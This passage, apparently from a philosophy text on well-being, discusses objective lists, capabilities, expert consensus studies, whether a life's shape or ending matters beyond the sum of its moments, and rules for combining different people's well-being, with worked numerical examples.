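A list looks arbitrary to many critics, who ask why it has these six goods and not others. Fletcher replies that every explanation stops somewhere, and that a hedonist can't explain why pleasure is good either. That is fair, but he has to leave six goods unexplained rather than one. To test an item such as friendship, he imagines two people whose lives contain exactly the same goods, then gives one of them more friendship. If her life now seems better, friendship probably belongs on the list. The test relies on intuition,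 so people who disagree about a good will often disagree about the result.

Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, tries to do without bare intuition. He argues that something belongs on the list if it meets all of these conditions:

- most people want it most of the time
- most people who get it welcome it, even if they had not wanted it
- the satisfaction lasts
- people who have overlooked its benefit can come to appreciate it
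- people miss it badly when they lose it

Revenge does not meet Reichlin's conditions for a good, because the satisfaction soon fades. Health does, although healthy people rarely notice it. Reichlin holds that people's reactions are evidence that something is good but do not make it good. His conditions are useful, but they seem to admit a secure income, which people want, welcome, take for granted and miss badly when they lose it. To exclude it, he would also need to ask, as Aristotle did, whether we would still choose a thing if it led to nothing else.

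### Goods that leave a person cold

A more troubling objection is that a list might include things that mean nothing to the person whose good it describes. The American philosopher Peter Railton wrote that it would be "intolerably alienated" to think that someone's good might fail to engage him in any way. For example, if filling a particular social role were good for people, a man who filled it would be doing well even if he loathed it.

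Fletcher answers that nobody can have any of his six goods and be indifferent to it. Nobody has a friend without feeling affection, or achieves something without aiming at it. These attitudes are part of the goods, so he can take account of what people care about without holding that wanting something makes it good. Finnis can't say this about life or knowledge, which people can have without caring about them.

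Fletcher's answer doesn't cover every case. A woman may work for years towards a doctorate and feel nothing when she gets it. She had the aim, so by his account she has the good, even though it no longer engages her.

Rawls's example of a man who could have been a mathematician but counts blades of grass shows both the appeal and the difficulty of a list. Finnis and Hurka can explain why his life seems impoverished, since it contains little worthwhile knowledge and probably few friends. He does quite well on Fletcher's list, because he has pleasure, presumably happiness, and an achievement of sorts each time he finishes a lawn. Fletcher would need an account of achievement that excludes trivial aims to disagree. But it seems wrong to say that the man would be better off doing mathematics that bored him.

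Hybrid theories are meant to handle both intuitions. On these theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person enjoys or cares about things that are worth caring about. Parfit suggested something like this in 1984. One simple version multiplies an activity's worth by the person's enjoyment of it, whereas a plain list would add the two.

| The man's activity | Worth | Enjoyment | Added | Multiplied |
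|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting grass happily | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Doing mathematics with no enjoyment | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Doing mathematics happily | 10 | 6 | 16 | 60 |

Addition and multiplication both rank doing mathematics happily first. Addition ranks doing mathematics while bored slightly above counting happily, while multiplication ranks it far below. Multiplication also fully meets Railton's objection, because nothing contributes to a person's well-being unless they respond to it.

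Multiplying enjoyment by worth gives the wrong results when a person suffers. If a toothache has an enjoyment of −5 and a worth of 0, the product is 0, which implies that the toothache isn't bad for the person at all. If someone hates doing mathematics, with an enjoyment of −5 and a worth of 10, the product is −50, and the misery would count for less if the work were more trivial. A hybrid theorist therefore needs separate rules for what makes a life worse.

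Irena presents a different problem because she doesn't care about freedom. On a hybrid theory, having it would do her no good unless she came to value it. The closer a theory comes to meeting Railton's requirement, the less basis it gives for criticizing the life of someone who has learned to want little. A theorist can reduce this problem by asking, as Reichlin does, what a person would care about after some experience of it, but then the good may not engage her now.

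### What a person can do and be

Sen avoided some of these problems by asking what people can do instead of what they enjoy. He uses "functionings" for the things a person does or is, such as having enough to eat, being literate or taking part in community life. A person's capability is the set of combinations of functionings she could really achieve, and she lives one of these combinations.

This lets Sen distinguish people whose lives look alike. Suppose another servant does the same work as Irena in the same kind of house, but she could have kept a shop or moved to the city. The two have similar functionings, but Irena's Q contains one option and the other servant's contains three. In Sen's best-known example, a man who fasts and a man who starves are both short of food, but only the man who fasts could eat.

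A large capability set (Q) does not guarantee that a life goes well. Someone with every opportunity may choose badly or fall into a depression, and having had other options does little to make up for that. Sen therefore distinguished the well-being a person achieves from the freedom to achieve it. Capabilities seem better suited to deciding what a society owes its members than to measuring how well their lives are going, although being able to choose may itself be part of a good life.

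Nussbaum thought that a just society must bring every citizen up to a threshold in ten capabilities:

- a life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, including safety from assault
- use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachment
- practical reason, meaning the ability to plan one's own life
- affiliation with others, on terms of respect
- living with concern for animals and nature
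- play
- control over one's political and material surroundings

A government can't make up for a shortfall in one capability by providing more of another. Adults are free not to use a capability, so a person with plenty of food may fast.

In 2004 Sen accepted lists of capabilities made for a particular purpose, such as measuring poverty, but objected to a fixed list that theorists settle for everyone without public discussion. He argued that what belongs on a list depends on its purpose and on social conditions, and that public discussion can change people's minds about what matters. Nussbaum replied that some freedoms are trivial or harmful, such as the freedom to harass women, and that a theory of justice has to say which ones count. She is right that public discussion can go badly, particularly where women have little voice in it. But her list also depends on people accepting and interpreting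 it, and she treated it as open to revision.

### Whether several goods fit on one scale

Aristotle observed that honour, wisdom and pleasure are not good in the same way, and used this against Plato's view that a single Form makes all good things good. Finnis went further and held that the basic goods are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure by which to rank them.

The main argument for incommensurability uses examples like a graduate who can become a lawyer or a clarinettist, where neither career seems better for her. If the two were equal, a slightly better-paid job in law would have to be better than music. Many people don't think it would be, so proponents conclude that the careers weren't equal to begin with. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", which she considers a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others suspect that one career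 is better but the graduate can't tell which, or that "better" is vague, and the example can't rule out either explanation.

Some lives can be compared without exact weights. Suppose Eva's life scores 8 for friendship and 3 for achievement, while Jon's scores 4 and 7. If the total weight of 1 is split between these two goods, Eva's life is better when friendship gets more than half, and Jon's is better when it gets less. If reasonable weights for friendship run from 0.4 to 0.6, they do not settle which life is better. But a third life that scores 3 for friendship and 2 for achievement is worse than both, whatever the weights. Sen recommended working with such incomplete rankings. They are often enough to identify serious deprivation, but often not enough to decide whether a government should provide more parks or more jobs.

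### Different people and cultures

An account of flourishing can list the same general goods for everyone and still allow for differences in how people realize them. Friendship, for example, may be good for all people but take different forms in Lagos and Oslo. The harder cases are those in which another tradition would deny that something on the list is a good.

The Confucian philosopher Mencius, who like Aristotle lived in the fourth century BC, thought that everyone is born with the beginnings of virtue. He argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and not because he hoped to win the parents' favour. Mencius called this compassion a sprout, as he did shame, deference and a sense of right and wrong. With care, the four grow into benevolence, righteousness, propriety and wisdom, much as barley grows in good soil. He urged rulers to make sure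 that people could support their parents and children before expecting them to be good.

According to Mencius, a gentleman has three delights, and ruling the world is not one of them. They are that his parents are alive and his brothers are well, that he has nothing to be ashamed of before Heaven or other people, and that he has the most talented pupils to teach. Classifying these as friendship, virtue and achievement loses much of what he meant, because a son's bond with his parents is not one friendship among others that he might have formed. Chinese thinkers, like Greek ones, had no single view of flourishing, and even Confucians disagreed. Xunzi, writing in the following century, thought that human nature was bad and that goodness took deliberate effort.

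A theory of what is good for people can easily sound paternalistic, even when its supporters don't want to force it on anyone. Force would often defeat the purpose, since goods such as friendship can't be imposed. But deciding for other people what counts as a good life is also paternalistic, in a subtler way. One remedy is to involve them in the decision. People with intellectual disabilities worked as co-researchers on *Conceptualising good mental health*, which produced a list that includes adequate support, help with communication, a suitable living environment and a healthy body. Philosophers' lists rarely mention support, perhaps because most philosophers can take it for granted.

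### What experts agreed on in 2026

Researchers have also tried to reach a common definition by polling experts. The psychologist Todd Kashdan complains in *Our Solution to Managing an Absurd 196 Dimensions of Well-Being* that one review found 196 dimensions of well-being in 99 questionnaires. In 2026, Matthew Iasiello, Kashdan and colleagues published a study in *Nature Mental Health* that used the Delphi method, which surveys a panel over several rounds.

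*Scientists identify 19 core dimensions of positive mental health* (Dolan, 2026) describes a panel of 122 academics from 26 countries and 11 disciplines, including psychiatry, economics and philosophy. They rated 26 candidate dimensions of positive mental health on a four-point scale from irrelevant to essential, and could suggest others. In the second round, they considered the suggestions and reconsidered the items they had not agreed on. Nineteen items reached the required 75 per cent agreement. Six had more than 90 per cent: meaning and purpose, life satisfaction, self-acceptance, connection, autonomy and happiness.

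The four accounts agree on the top six items but differ on the other 13. Dolan's list and the one in Adelaide University's *What does it mean to be well?* (2026) include a sense of safety, where Kashdan's has social contribution. The American Psychiatric Association's *Defining Mental Well-Being* (2026) includes a positive view of people and society, which Kashdan lists among the items the panel left out.

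The panel's agreement is useful because researchers who measure the same things under the same names can compare their results. The agreement is much weaker evidence about what is good for people in itself. Experts on mental health know a great deal about what causes depression or helps people recover, but they can't learn from this whether autonomy is valuable apart from its effects. The panel's members may also agree because they have similar backgrounds. Only about a tenth of the academics invited took part, and about 84 per cent of those were white. Iasiello told Dolan that the list almost certainly reflects a Western view, and gave *ikigai*, a Japanese idea of what makes life worth living, as an example of something that might not fit the list.

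Other panels have produced different lists. In *Contours of Positive Mental Health*, a Delphi study from India, the dimensions included contentment and gratitude, and acceptance of reality. Kauppi, Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Building Consensus on Domains of Wellness Using Finnish and International Expert Panels*, asked about wellness instead, and both panels included exercise and nutrition. The 2026 study was about mental health, so the fact that physical health reached only 62.8 per cent is no reason to leave it out of flourishing.

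The panel also had trouble separating the parts of positive mental health from its causes. According to Kashdan, the list left out physical health, income and housing because they help produce well-being but are not well-being itself. But when the panel rated the accepted items from 0 (a driver) to 100 (an outcome), autonomy averaged about 29 and a sense of safety about 32. If being mainly a cause is a reason to leave out housing, it should count against autonomy too. Iasiello said that most of the 19 items could be either drivers or outcomes, depending on the research question.

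The study defines autonomy as the perception that one's choices are one's own, together with the ability to express oneself, whereas Finnis and Nussbaum wanted people to actually direct their own lives. Irena might well feel that staying in the house is her own choice, so she could score high on a questionnaire that measures that perception.

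## From good moments to a good life

Suppose we had agreed on what is good for people and could give Irena a score for each of her fifty years. We would still need a rule for turning those scores into a verdict on her life so far. The obvious rule is to add them, as Bentham did with pleasure. Someone who rejects hedonism can add up friendship and knowledge instead, if both can be measured on one scale.

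### Adding up the years

Divide a life into four periods of twenty years, and let w₁ to w₄ stand for how well the person is doing in each. On the additive rule, the value of the life is

W = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄

The periods of one woman's life score 2, 4, 6 and 8, and those of another's score 8, 6, 4 and 2. Both lives add up to 20, so the rule ranks them equal, but many people would rather have the first. If the last period of the declining life scored 2.1 instead of 2, the rule would rank that life higher.

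In philosophy, "atomism" is the view that a life's value depends only on how good its moments are, and "holism" is the denial of that view. Raibley's *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being* attributes two further claims to atomists: how well someone is doing at one time doesn't depend on what happens at any other time, and the order of good and bad times makes no difference. Holists reject at least part of this. Some value an even life, some a high peak, some a certain minimum length, and many value improvement. The table turns a few of these ideas into crude formulas. The last life in the table is that of a woman who dies at forty.

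| Rule | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 9, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the periods | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Average them | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Count only the best period | 8 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Add them, counting the last one twice | 28 | 22 | 25 | 27 |
| Add them, plus half the change from first to last | 23 | 17 | 20 | 18 |

Averaging, like adding, ignores order, so it gives no reason to prefer the rising life. It also implies that the woman who died at forty would have had a worse life if she had lived another twenty years at 8.

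Atomists usually reply that people who prefer the rising life are not imagining two lives with equal totals. They may assume that an adult's triumphs are greater than a child's, or that someone in decline will spend her old age regretting what she lost, though that regret should already be counted in her total. This probably explains some of the preference, but it is hard to know how much, because people have little practice imagining a childhood and a retirement that are exactly as good as each other.

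### When later events change earlier ones

The American philosopher Michael Slote compared two politicians. One struggles for years and gains high office late in life, while the other holds the same office as a young man, loses it and never gets it back. Slote thought the first man was more fortunate because goods count for more when they come later.

The philosopher David Velleman agrees about the politicians but rejects the explanation. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), he imagines offering one of them a choice between ten years of success in his thirties and ten in his fifties, without telling him anything else about his life. Velleman suspects that the man wouldn't care which he got until he learned that the later success would come at the end of a long climb and the earlier one just before a fall.

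Velleman concludes that later events can change what earlier ones mean, and therefore how much the earlier ones contribute to the life as a whole. If a struggling politician finally wins an election, his years of effort prove worthwhile. If he wins the lottery instead and retires, the effort was pointless, even if he is just as well off every day from then on as he would have been in office.

Velleman's best example compares two lives. In one, a person has ten unhappy years of marriage, divorces, and immediately remarries happily. In the other, the ten unhappy years lead to a happy marriage with the same partner. Velleman stipulates that the two lives are equally good at every moment. But he thinks the second life can be better, because the person who stayed regards the ten years as the foundation of later happiness, while the person who divorced regards them as wasted.

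A desire theorist might say that the second life is better because it fulfils the wish to make the first marriage work. Velleman answers by supposing that the person also wished just as strongly, all through the bad years, to start again with someone else. Each life then fulfils one wish and frustrates the other, but Velleman still prefers the life in which the effort paid off.

If Velleman is right, no formula that uses only the scores and their order can give the value of a life, because the marriages have the same scores in the same order. Counting the last period twice or adding a bonus for improvement wouldn't help. He thinks people have an interest in doing well at each moment and a separate interest in having a good life, and that some losses of the second kind can't be made up by any number of pleasant days.

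He also explains why we should not expect the value of moments to add up. Two egg rolls are worth less than twice as much as one, while an egg roll with plum sauce is worth more than the egg roll and the sauce separately. When we judge how someone is doing on Tuesday, we leave out how Tuesday combines with the rest of her life, so adding Tuesday's score to Wednesday's can miss the effect of the combination. This makes it reasonable to doubt the sum but doesn't show that it is wrong, because someone might think that well-being, unlike egg rolls, is worth the same however much of it a person has already had.

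Velleman's view of the marriages is awkward for anyone still deciding whether to leave. After ten bad years, a woman might expect to be equally happy whether she stays or remarries. His view gives her a reason to stay, which is to keep those years from having been a waste. Economists call this reasoning the sunk cost fallacy. Velleman can say that it is a fallacy only with money, and that people reasonably care whether their efforts came to anything. But the same reasoning also leads people to stay in marriages that never improve.

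### What the slope is a sign of

Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, compares the football star O. J. Simpson, who went from fame to prison, with an invented woman who grows up around gangs, goes to prison for armed robbery and later becomes a celebrated basketball coach. Dorsey thinks there is something good about her life that Simpson's lacks, even if Simpson never minded the contrast with his past and she never particularly wanted a life that improved.

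Dorsey also denies that improvement is good in itself. In his "lost weekend", he has a wonderful Friday night, drinks too much, feels awful on Saturday and is slightly better by Sunday. In the "found weekend", the hangover comes first and the wonderful evening is on Sunday. If improvement were good in itself, the found weekend should be better, but Dorsey thinks it isn't. The American philosopher Joshua Glasgow, who thinks that losing well-being is bad in itself, accepts that the found weekend is better. Many people would probably prefer to have the party on Sunday, but perhaps only because they enjoy looking forward to it.

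For Dorsey, an upward slope matters as a sign of something else, usually the success of a long-term project. The coach's years in prison became part of such a success, while Simpson's early triumphs became part of a failure. The sign is imperfect, because someone who completes her life's work at forty and then declines may have a life that is no worse for it. This view explains the weekends well, since a weekend is too short for a long-term project.

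Dorsey thinks the shape of a life can matter in this way even if we judge the life by adding up the goods in it. We can count a successful project as a further good, and let later events affect how good earlier moments were. For instance, he says the trophy Simpson won as a student was worth less to Simpson because of what came later. Velleman finds this hard to believe. If a poor child's hopes come true when she is forty, we say that her later life made up for her early years, not that those years weren't so bad after all. Velleman seems right about ordinary speech, and his view also lets us say how well someone is doing now, whereas on Dorsey's view the answer may depend on events that are decades away.

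### Keeping the sum

Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, try to keep the past fixed and still add. They divide how well a person is doing at a moment into three parts:

- what is good for her in the moment taken by itself
- what is good about the moment in the light of her past
- what is good about it given what she expects, or could expect, from the future

Hersch and Weltman use the example of the Nobel Prize. A winner may be too nervous to enjoy the prospect, too stunned to enjoy the ceremony and too modest to dwell on it afterwards. The prize does her little good if we judge by her feelings. They reply that from the day she receives it, each moment of her life is better because of the work behind it, whether or not she thinks about it. They can treat the marriages the same way. The happy years after the trouble are worth more to the person who stayed because of how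 they came about, and nothing about the bad years has to change.

This is neat, but it has an odd result. If the past improves every later moment, a scientist who wins at forty and lives to ninety gets fifty years of benefit, while one who wins for the same work a week before dying gets only a week's worth. Most people would say the two achievements improved the scientists' lives about equally. Hersch and Weltman allow that moments after death might count as well, which could close the gap, but only on theories that let events after death benefit someone. The view also makes atomism much weaker, because it lets a moment's value depend on the previous ten years, and a holist may think this concedes her main point.

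The American philosopher Richard Kraut defends a stricter form of adding. In a chapter that shares Velleman's title, *Well-Being and Time*, he holds that we judge a whole life by adding the good in it and subtracting the bad, with every period counting equally. He thinks a life's story matters only when it affects what the person experiences. Kraut could point out that regarding ten years as wasted is itself unpleasant, so the divorced person is probably worse off each day than Velleman stipulates. But if we keep the stipulation, Kraut has to call the two lives equal, a conclusion many people reject.

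### Good endings

Guy Fletcher, whose list of six goods appeared in the previous section, makes the newest holist proposal in *All's Well That Ends Well* (*The Philosophical Quarterly*, 2025). He argues that the slope of a life matters little or not at all, and that people are responding to how the life ends.

Fletcher imagines a rich old man who lost all memory of his first forty years in an accident and pays someone to investigate them. The investigator tells him, as good news, that those years were horrible, so his life has gone uphill. Nobody would welcome this news. Fletcher also imagines parents who move to a slightly worse town so that their child's life will improve later. If a rising life were better as such, they would have at least some reason to move, but it seems to him that they have none. A defender of rising lives can reply that the lost well-being always outweighs the better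 shape, but Fletcher finds that "always" suspicious. His cases count against valuing the slope for its own sake, but less against Velleman's view, because the old man's horrible youth didn't lead to anything and so wasn't redeemed by his later success.

Fletcher himself thinks that how well someone is doing at the very end of her life counts for more than how well she is doing at any other time. He thinks it is worse to learn that someone we loved died in pain than to learn that she suffered equally in middle age. He would also choose a vet who gives painful vaccinations and painless euthanasia over one who does the reverse, even for a dog that forgets the vaccination at once.

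These examples are persuasive about dying, but they do less to explain the preference that started the debate. Fletcher suggests that the end of a life may be as short as the person's last hours. Suppose the life that scores 8, 6, 4 and 2 ended with a lovely afternoon with the family, and the rising life ended with a miserable one. If the other hours still balanced, the declining life would be better by Fletcher's rule, but most people who preferred the rising life would surely still prefer it.

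### Only whole lives

All of these philosophers assume that a person can be doing well or badly at a particular time. In *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, Bramble argues instead that only whole lives go well or badly. On his view, when a woman says that her twenties were the best years of her life, she can mean only that they contributed a great deal to how well her life goes overall.

One of his reasons is double counting. If doing well during a second, a day and a year all mattered in themselves, along with the whole life, we would have to add them all together to know how fortunate someone was, which is absurd. Atomists have a good answer. They add only the smallest items, such as Jones's degree of happiness at noon, and treat days and years as totals of these.

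Bramble's argument is about more than words. He still lets us ask what a year contributed to a life, but the answer may depend on the other years. If it does, there is no fact about how Irena is doing in 2026 that we could find out in 2026. That is hard to accept if she is in agony, because we seem to know that things are going badly for her without knowing anything about the rest of her life.

### How long is long enough

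Adding up moments also means that a life can gain value without limit by getting longer, which is why the oyster did so well on Bentham's sum. Kraut (2024) traces the puzzle to the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who accepted that a long enough oyster-like life would be better than any human one. If eighty human years are worth 8 each, they total 640, and an oyster's life worth 0.1 a year overtakes that total after 6,400 years.

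One way to avoid concluding that a long enough oyster life is better than a human one is to refuse to add up the value of moments. Kraut wants to add and still avoid that conclusion, so he holds that there are two orders of value, and that no amount of the lower can match the higher. In effect, each life has a total for each order, and the lower totals matter only when the higher ones are tied. If the human life has 640 units of higher value and the oyster's has none, the human life is better however long the oyster lives.

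The difficulty is where to draw the line. Many people would choose eight hundred years at 7.9 over eighty years at 8. If each further step lowers the level by another 0.1 and makes the life ten times longer, then after 79 steps in total the level is 0.1, and the life is the oyster's. Kraut has to say that at some step a tiny drop in quality outweighs any gain in length. That is surprising, though possible, since a small drop might remove the last of some important capacity. Someone who takes the longer life every time has to accept McTaggart's conclusion or deny that a series of improvements must end in something better.

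Aristotle, by contrast, says that happiness requires a complete life, but he never says how many years that takes. He doesn't think that longer is always better, since later in the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that a good man would choose one year of noble life over many humdrum ones. Length seems to be a condition for flourishing because it takes years to raise children or serve a city well. Beyond that point, extra years seem to matter only for what a person does with them.

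The Athenian statesman Solon was said to have advised King Croesus to call no man happy until he is dead. Velleman sees some wisdom in this, since a life's story can still go wrong. Aristotle thinks it absurd that we could truly call a man happy only once his happiness is over. But he also thinks that if we judged the man by his fortunes from day to day, we would keep changing our minds and make him "a chameleon". He answers that virtuous activity lasts better than luck, so we can usually call a good man happy while he is alive, unless he suffers a disaster like Priam's.

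### Cold water and short biographies

Most of these arguments rest on what people prefer when they compare lives, and psychologists have found that such comparisons can be badly mistaken. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and three colleagues asked 32 students to hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for sixty seconds. In another trial the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for thirty more seconds while the temperature rose to 15°C, which still hurt. When the students had to choose one trial to repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one.

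Three years later Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier studied patients who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. Some procedures took four minutes and others more than an hour, but a procedure's length had almost no effect on how bad patients later said it had been. Those later ratings tracked the pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes.

For the first two lives in the table, the average of the best period and the last is 8 for the rising life and 5 for the declining one. People who judged lives the way those patients judged a colonoscopy would therefore prefer the rising life, regardless of which life was actually better.

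Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi tested this on whole lives in 2001. Participants read about a woman, Jen, who was extremely happy until she died suddenly and painlessly in a car accident. In some versions she lived five more years, which were pleasant but less happy than before. Those extra years made her life seem less desirable. When Jen's life had been very unhappy, five extra years that were bad, but less bad than before, made it seem better. Doubling her lifespan from thirty years to sixty made hardly any difference.

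A holist could say that the participants were right about which life was more desirable. Fletcher accepts that it can be better to die at a high point than to live on at a lower level that is still good. But Diener and his colleagues also asked how much *total* happiness Jen had had, and participants again gave a lower answer when her life included the extra pleasant years. That is a mistake on any theory, since thirty years at 8 come to 240 and five more at 4 make 260. People who get the total wrong because of the ending may well be making the same mistake when they judge how desirable the life was.

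The students in Kahneman's experiment also seem to have made a mistake, since the longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. One can defend them on the grounds that the longer trial left a better memory, which is worth having. That is a good reason for a doctor to end a colonoscopy gently, particularly if the patient needs another one. But it doesn't support the view that the ending has special importance apart from its effects.

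The experiments therefore weaken the case for any theory that relies on quick reactions to rising lives or good endings, and Fletcher's relies on them most. They don't undermine Velleman's example of the two marriages, which have the same worst years, length and happy ending. A habit of judging by peaks and endings can't explain why anyone prefers one marriage to the other. The best evidence for holism comes from cases like this, in which only the connection between events differs.

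### Measuring by the day, the year or the life

An atomist's ideal record of a life would contain reports the person made in the moment, many times a day, for as long as they lived. Kahneman's results are a good reason to ask people during an experience rather than afterwards. A holist could have that entire record and still not know whether the person's marriage had been a complete waste. She would also have to ask about projects and relationships, preferably late in life, although that is when people remember their early years least reliably.

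Most surveys ask people to judge a period longer than a mood but shorter than a life. According to *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025), the standard question is how satisfied people are with their lives "nowadays", on a scale from 0 to 10. Anyone who adds up the answers over the years has to decide which score is neutral, because the question doesn't specify one. If it is 0, ten more years at 3 add 30 to the value of a life. If it is 4, those years subtract 10, and the person would have been better off dying sooner.

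In *Featured Research*, a summary of his book for the University of Liverpool, Bramble argues that governments should aim more explicitly at making people's whole lives better. The point holds even if people can have good and bad years. Imagine two towns where, every year, half the people answer 2 and half answer 8. In the first town, everyone spends half of life at each level, while in the second, the same people answer 2 all their lives. A yearly survey of current residents gives identical results for both towns, and only a survey that follows the same people for decades could reveal the difference.

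## Combining the flourishing of different people

Suppose we can give each person's whole life a single score for how well it goes. With the mine, Ana's life scores 90 and Ben's scores 40. With the orchard, both score 60, so the mine is better for Ana by 30 points and worse for Ben by 20. To choose between them, we have to judge whether Ana's gain outweighs Ben's loss. We leave out the dead and the unborn for now, since decisions that change who exists, or how many people do, raise further problems.

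### What rankings leave out

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a community could choose using only each person's ranking of the options. Ana ranks the mine first and Ben ranks the orchard first. Their opposite rankings don't show that she gains more than he loses, or that his life would be the worse of the two.

Adding more people and more options doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three neighbours vote on a mine, an orchard and a reservoir. The first ranks them in that order, the second ranks them orchard, reservoir, mine, and the third ranks them reservoir, mine, orchard. Two of the three prefer the mine to the orchard, two prefer the orchard to the reservoir, and two prefer the reservoir to the mine, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking.

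Arrow proved that other methods fail too. He wanted a method that meets all of these conditions:

- it works whatever rankings people have
- it produces a complete ranking with no circles
- if everyone prefers one option to another, the community's ranking agrees
- how the community ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two
- nobody is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail

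When there are at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings meets all of Arrow's conditions. Arrow thought that comparing one person's well-being with another's had no meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Sen argued in 1970 that if rankings contain too little information to judge what is best for a community, we should use more information, including such comparisons.

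To add up different people's well-being, we need a common unit, so that one point for Ben is as much as one point for Ana. Without one, we could double both of Ben's figures without changing what they mean, just as we can restate a length in other units. The mine would then total 90 + 80 = 170 and the orchard 60 + 120 = 180, so the better sum would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. We don't need to know whether Ana or Ben is better off, because if we add 60 to both of Ben's figures, the mine still leads by 10.

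Other rules require different comparisons. For example, someone who considers only the worst-off person has to know who that person is, and adding 60 to Ben's figures would make Ana the worst-off.

How hard it is to compare different people's well-being depends on what well-being is. The encyclopedia suggests that pleasure is hard to compare because each person feels only her own. A desire theorist could give everyone 0 for the outcome they want least and 1 for the one they want most. But then someone who is content with cheap food counts as no better off than someone who is satisfied only by caviar and gets it, which seems an unfair basis for dividing a budget. People's health and friendships are easier to compare. Still, hardly anyone doubts that a man in agony is worse off than a woman with a mild itch, and many decisions don't require a more exact comparison.

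### Three rules for Ana and Ben

If w₁ to wₙ stand for the lifetime well-being of n people, the simplest rule is the sum:

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

On the priority view, a gain counts for more the worse off the person who receives it. The formula puts each figure through a function f that rises more and more slowly, and then adds:

W = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

Maximin looks only at the person who is worst off:

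W = the smallest of w₁, w₂, … , wₙ

The table gives three versions of the priority view, from weak to strong.

| Rule | Mine (90 and 40) | Orchard (60 and 60) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 130 | 120 | Mine |
| Priority, f(w) = √w | 15.8 | 15.5 | Mine |
| Priority, f(w) = ln w | 8.19 | 8.19 | Tie |
| Priority, f(w) = −100/w | −3.61 | −3.33 | Orchard |
| Maximin | 40 | 60 | Orchard |

The logarithmic version ranks the two outcomes equally, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the original figures, and 90 × 40 and 60 × 60 are both 3,600. With these weights, a small gain to Ben at 40 counts two and a quarter times as much as the same gain to Ana at 90. The encyclopedia's formula for the priority view raises each figure to a power between 0 and 1, and every such power gives the mine the higher total. Accepting the priority view therefore doesn't settle the dispute in Ben's favour.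 Its supporters also have to say how much priority he gets, and it is hard to see what could justify choosing −100/w over the logarithm except our intuitions about the results.

The priority view also needs a scale whose zero is not arbitrary. If we add 10 to all four figures, the logarithmic tie disappears and the mine wins, since 100 × 50 is more than 70 × 70. In the valley's figures, zero stands for a neutral life, but few measures in use have such a zero. Roberts (2006) makes the related point in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even someone who can compare both gains and levels between people must use rules that ignore a range of facts about distribution. A logarithm also has no value at zero or below, so anyone who uses it needs a separate rule for lives that are worse than neutral.

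Maximin is simpler but very strict. If the mine gave Ana 1,000 and Ben 59, maximin would still favour the orchard. It also treats two outcomes as equal whenever the worst-off person does equally well in both, however the others fare. A refinement, leximin, breaks such ties by comparing how the second-worst-off person does in each outcome, then the third, and so on. Rawls endorsed leximin, though he applied it to goods such as income and liberties rather than to well-being itself.

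None of these rules gives equality any value of its own. A supporter of the priority view wants to help Ben because his life is going badly, and would want to just as much if Ana had never existed. An egalitarian thinks the gap between them is bad in itself, so she has some reason to favour the orchard even if she gives Ben's gains no extra weight. She also has to accept that lowering Ana to Ben's level would be better in one respect, though it would benefit nobody.

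### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The Hungarian-born economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that reasonable views about risk lead to a sum. d’Aspremont and Mongin (2010), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, describe the theorem as one of his main arguments for utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total. He had three premises:

- each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up
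- a moral observer, who judges what is better for everyone together, also ranks prospects by expected utility
- if every person is indifferent between two prospects, so is the observer

It follows that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of everyone else's:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

Two coin tosses show why. In the shared toss, heads gives Ana 90 and Ben 40, and tails gives both 0. In the split toss, heads gives Ana 90 and Ben 0, and tails gives Ana 0 and Ben 40. In either toss, Ana has an even chance of 90 or 0 and Ben has an even chance of 40 or 0, so neither minds which toss is used. By the third premise, the observer doesn't mind either. The observer values a toss at the average of its two results. So if the result in which both get 0 has a value of 0, the value of Ana's 90 and Ben's 40 together must equal the value of her 90 alone plus the value of his 40 alone.

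That gives a sum of some kind, and a similar argument shows that it is a plain weighted sum. Ana is indifferent between a certain 45 and an even chance of 90 or 0. If nothing changes for Ben, the observer must be indifferent too, so the observer values 90 for Ana exactly twice as much as 45.

Egalitarians will reject the coin-toss step of the argument, because the split toss always leaves one person much better off than the other. Supporters of the priority view can accept that step, since they also add up separate contributions, but they have to reject the next one. They would rather Ana had the certain 45, even though Ana has no preference. This is an uncomfortable position when she is the only person affected.

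The theorem does not determine how much weight each person's flourishing gets. Equal weights require a further premise that everyone counts alike. They also require a common unit, which brings back the problem of comparing one person's flourishing with another's.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount that Harsanyi's work was acclaimed as pathbreaking until Sen objected that it was hardly relevant to social ethics. The utilities in the theorem represent how people choose between risks, and they may not measure well-being. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the British philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection". Suppose Ana and Ben are both cautious, each with a utility equal to the logarithm of their own well-being. Adding their utilities then gives the logarithmic version of the priority view, and the mine and the orchard tie.

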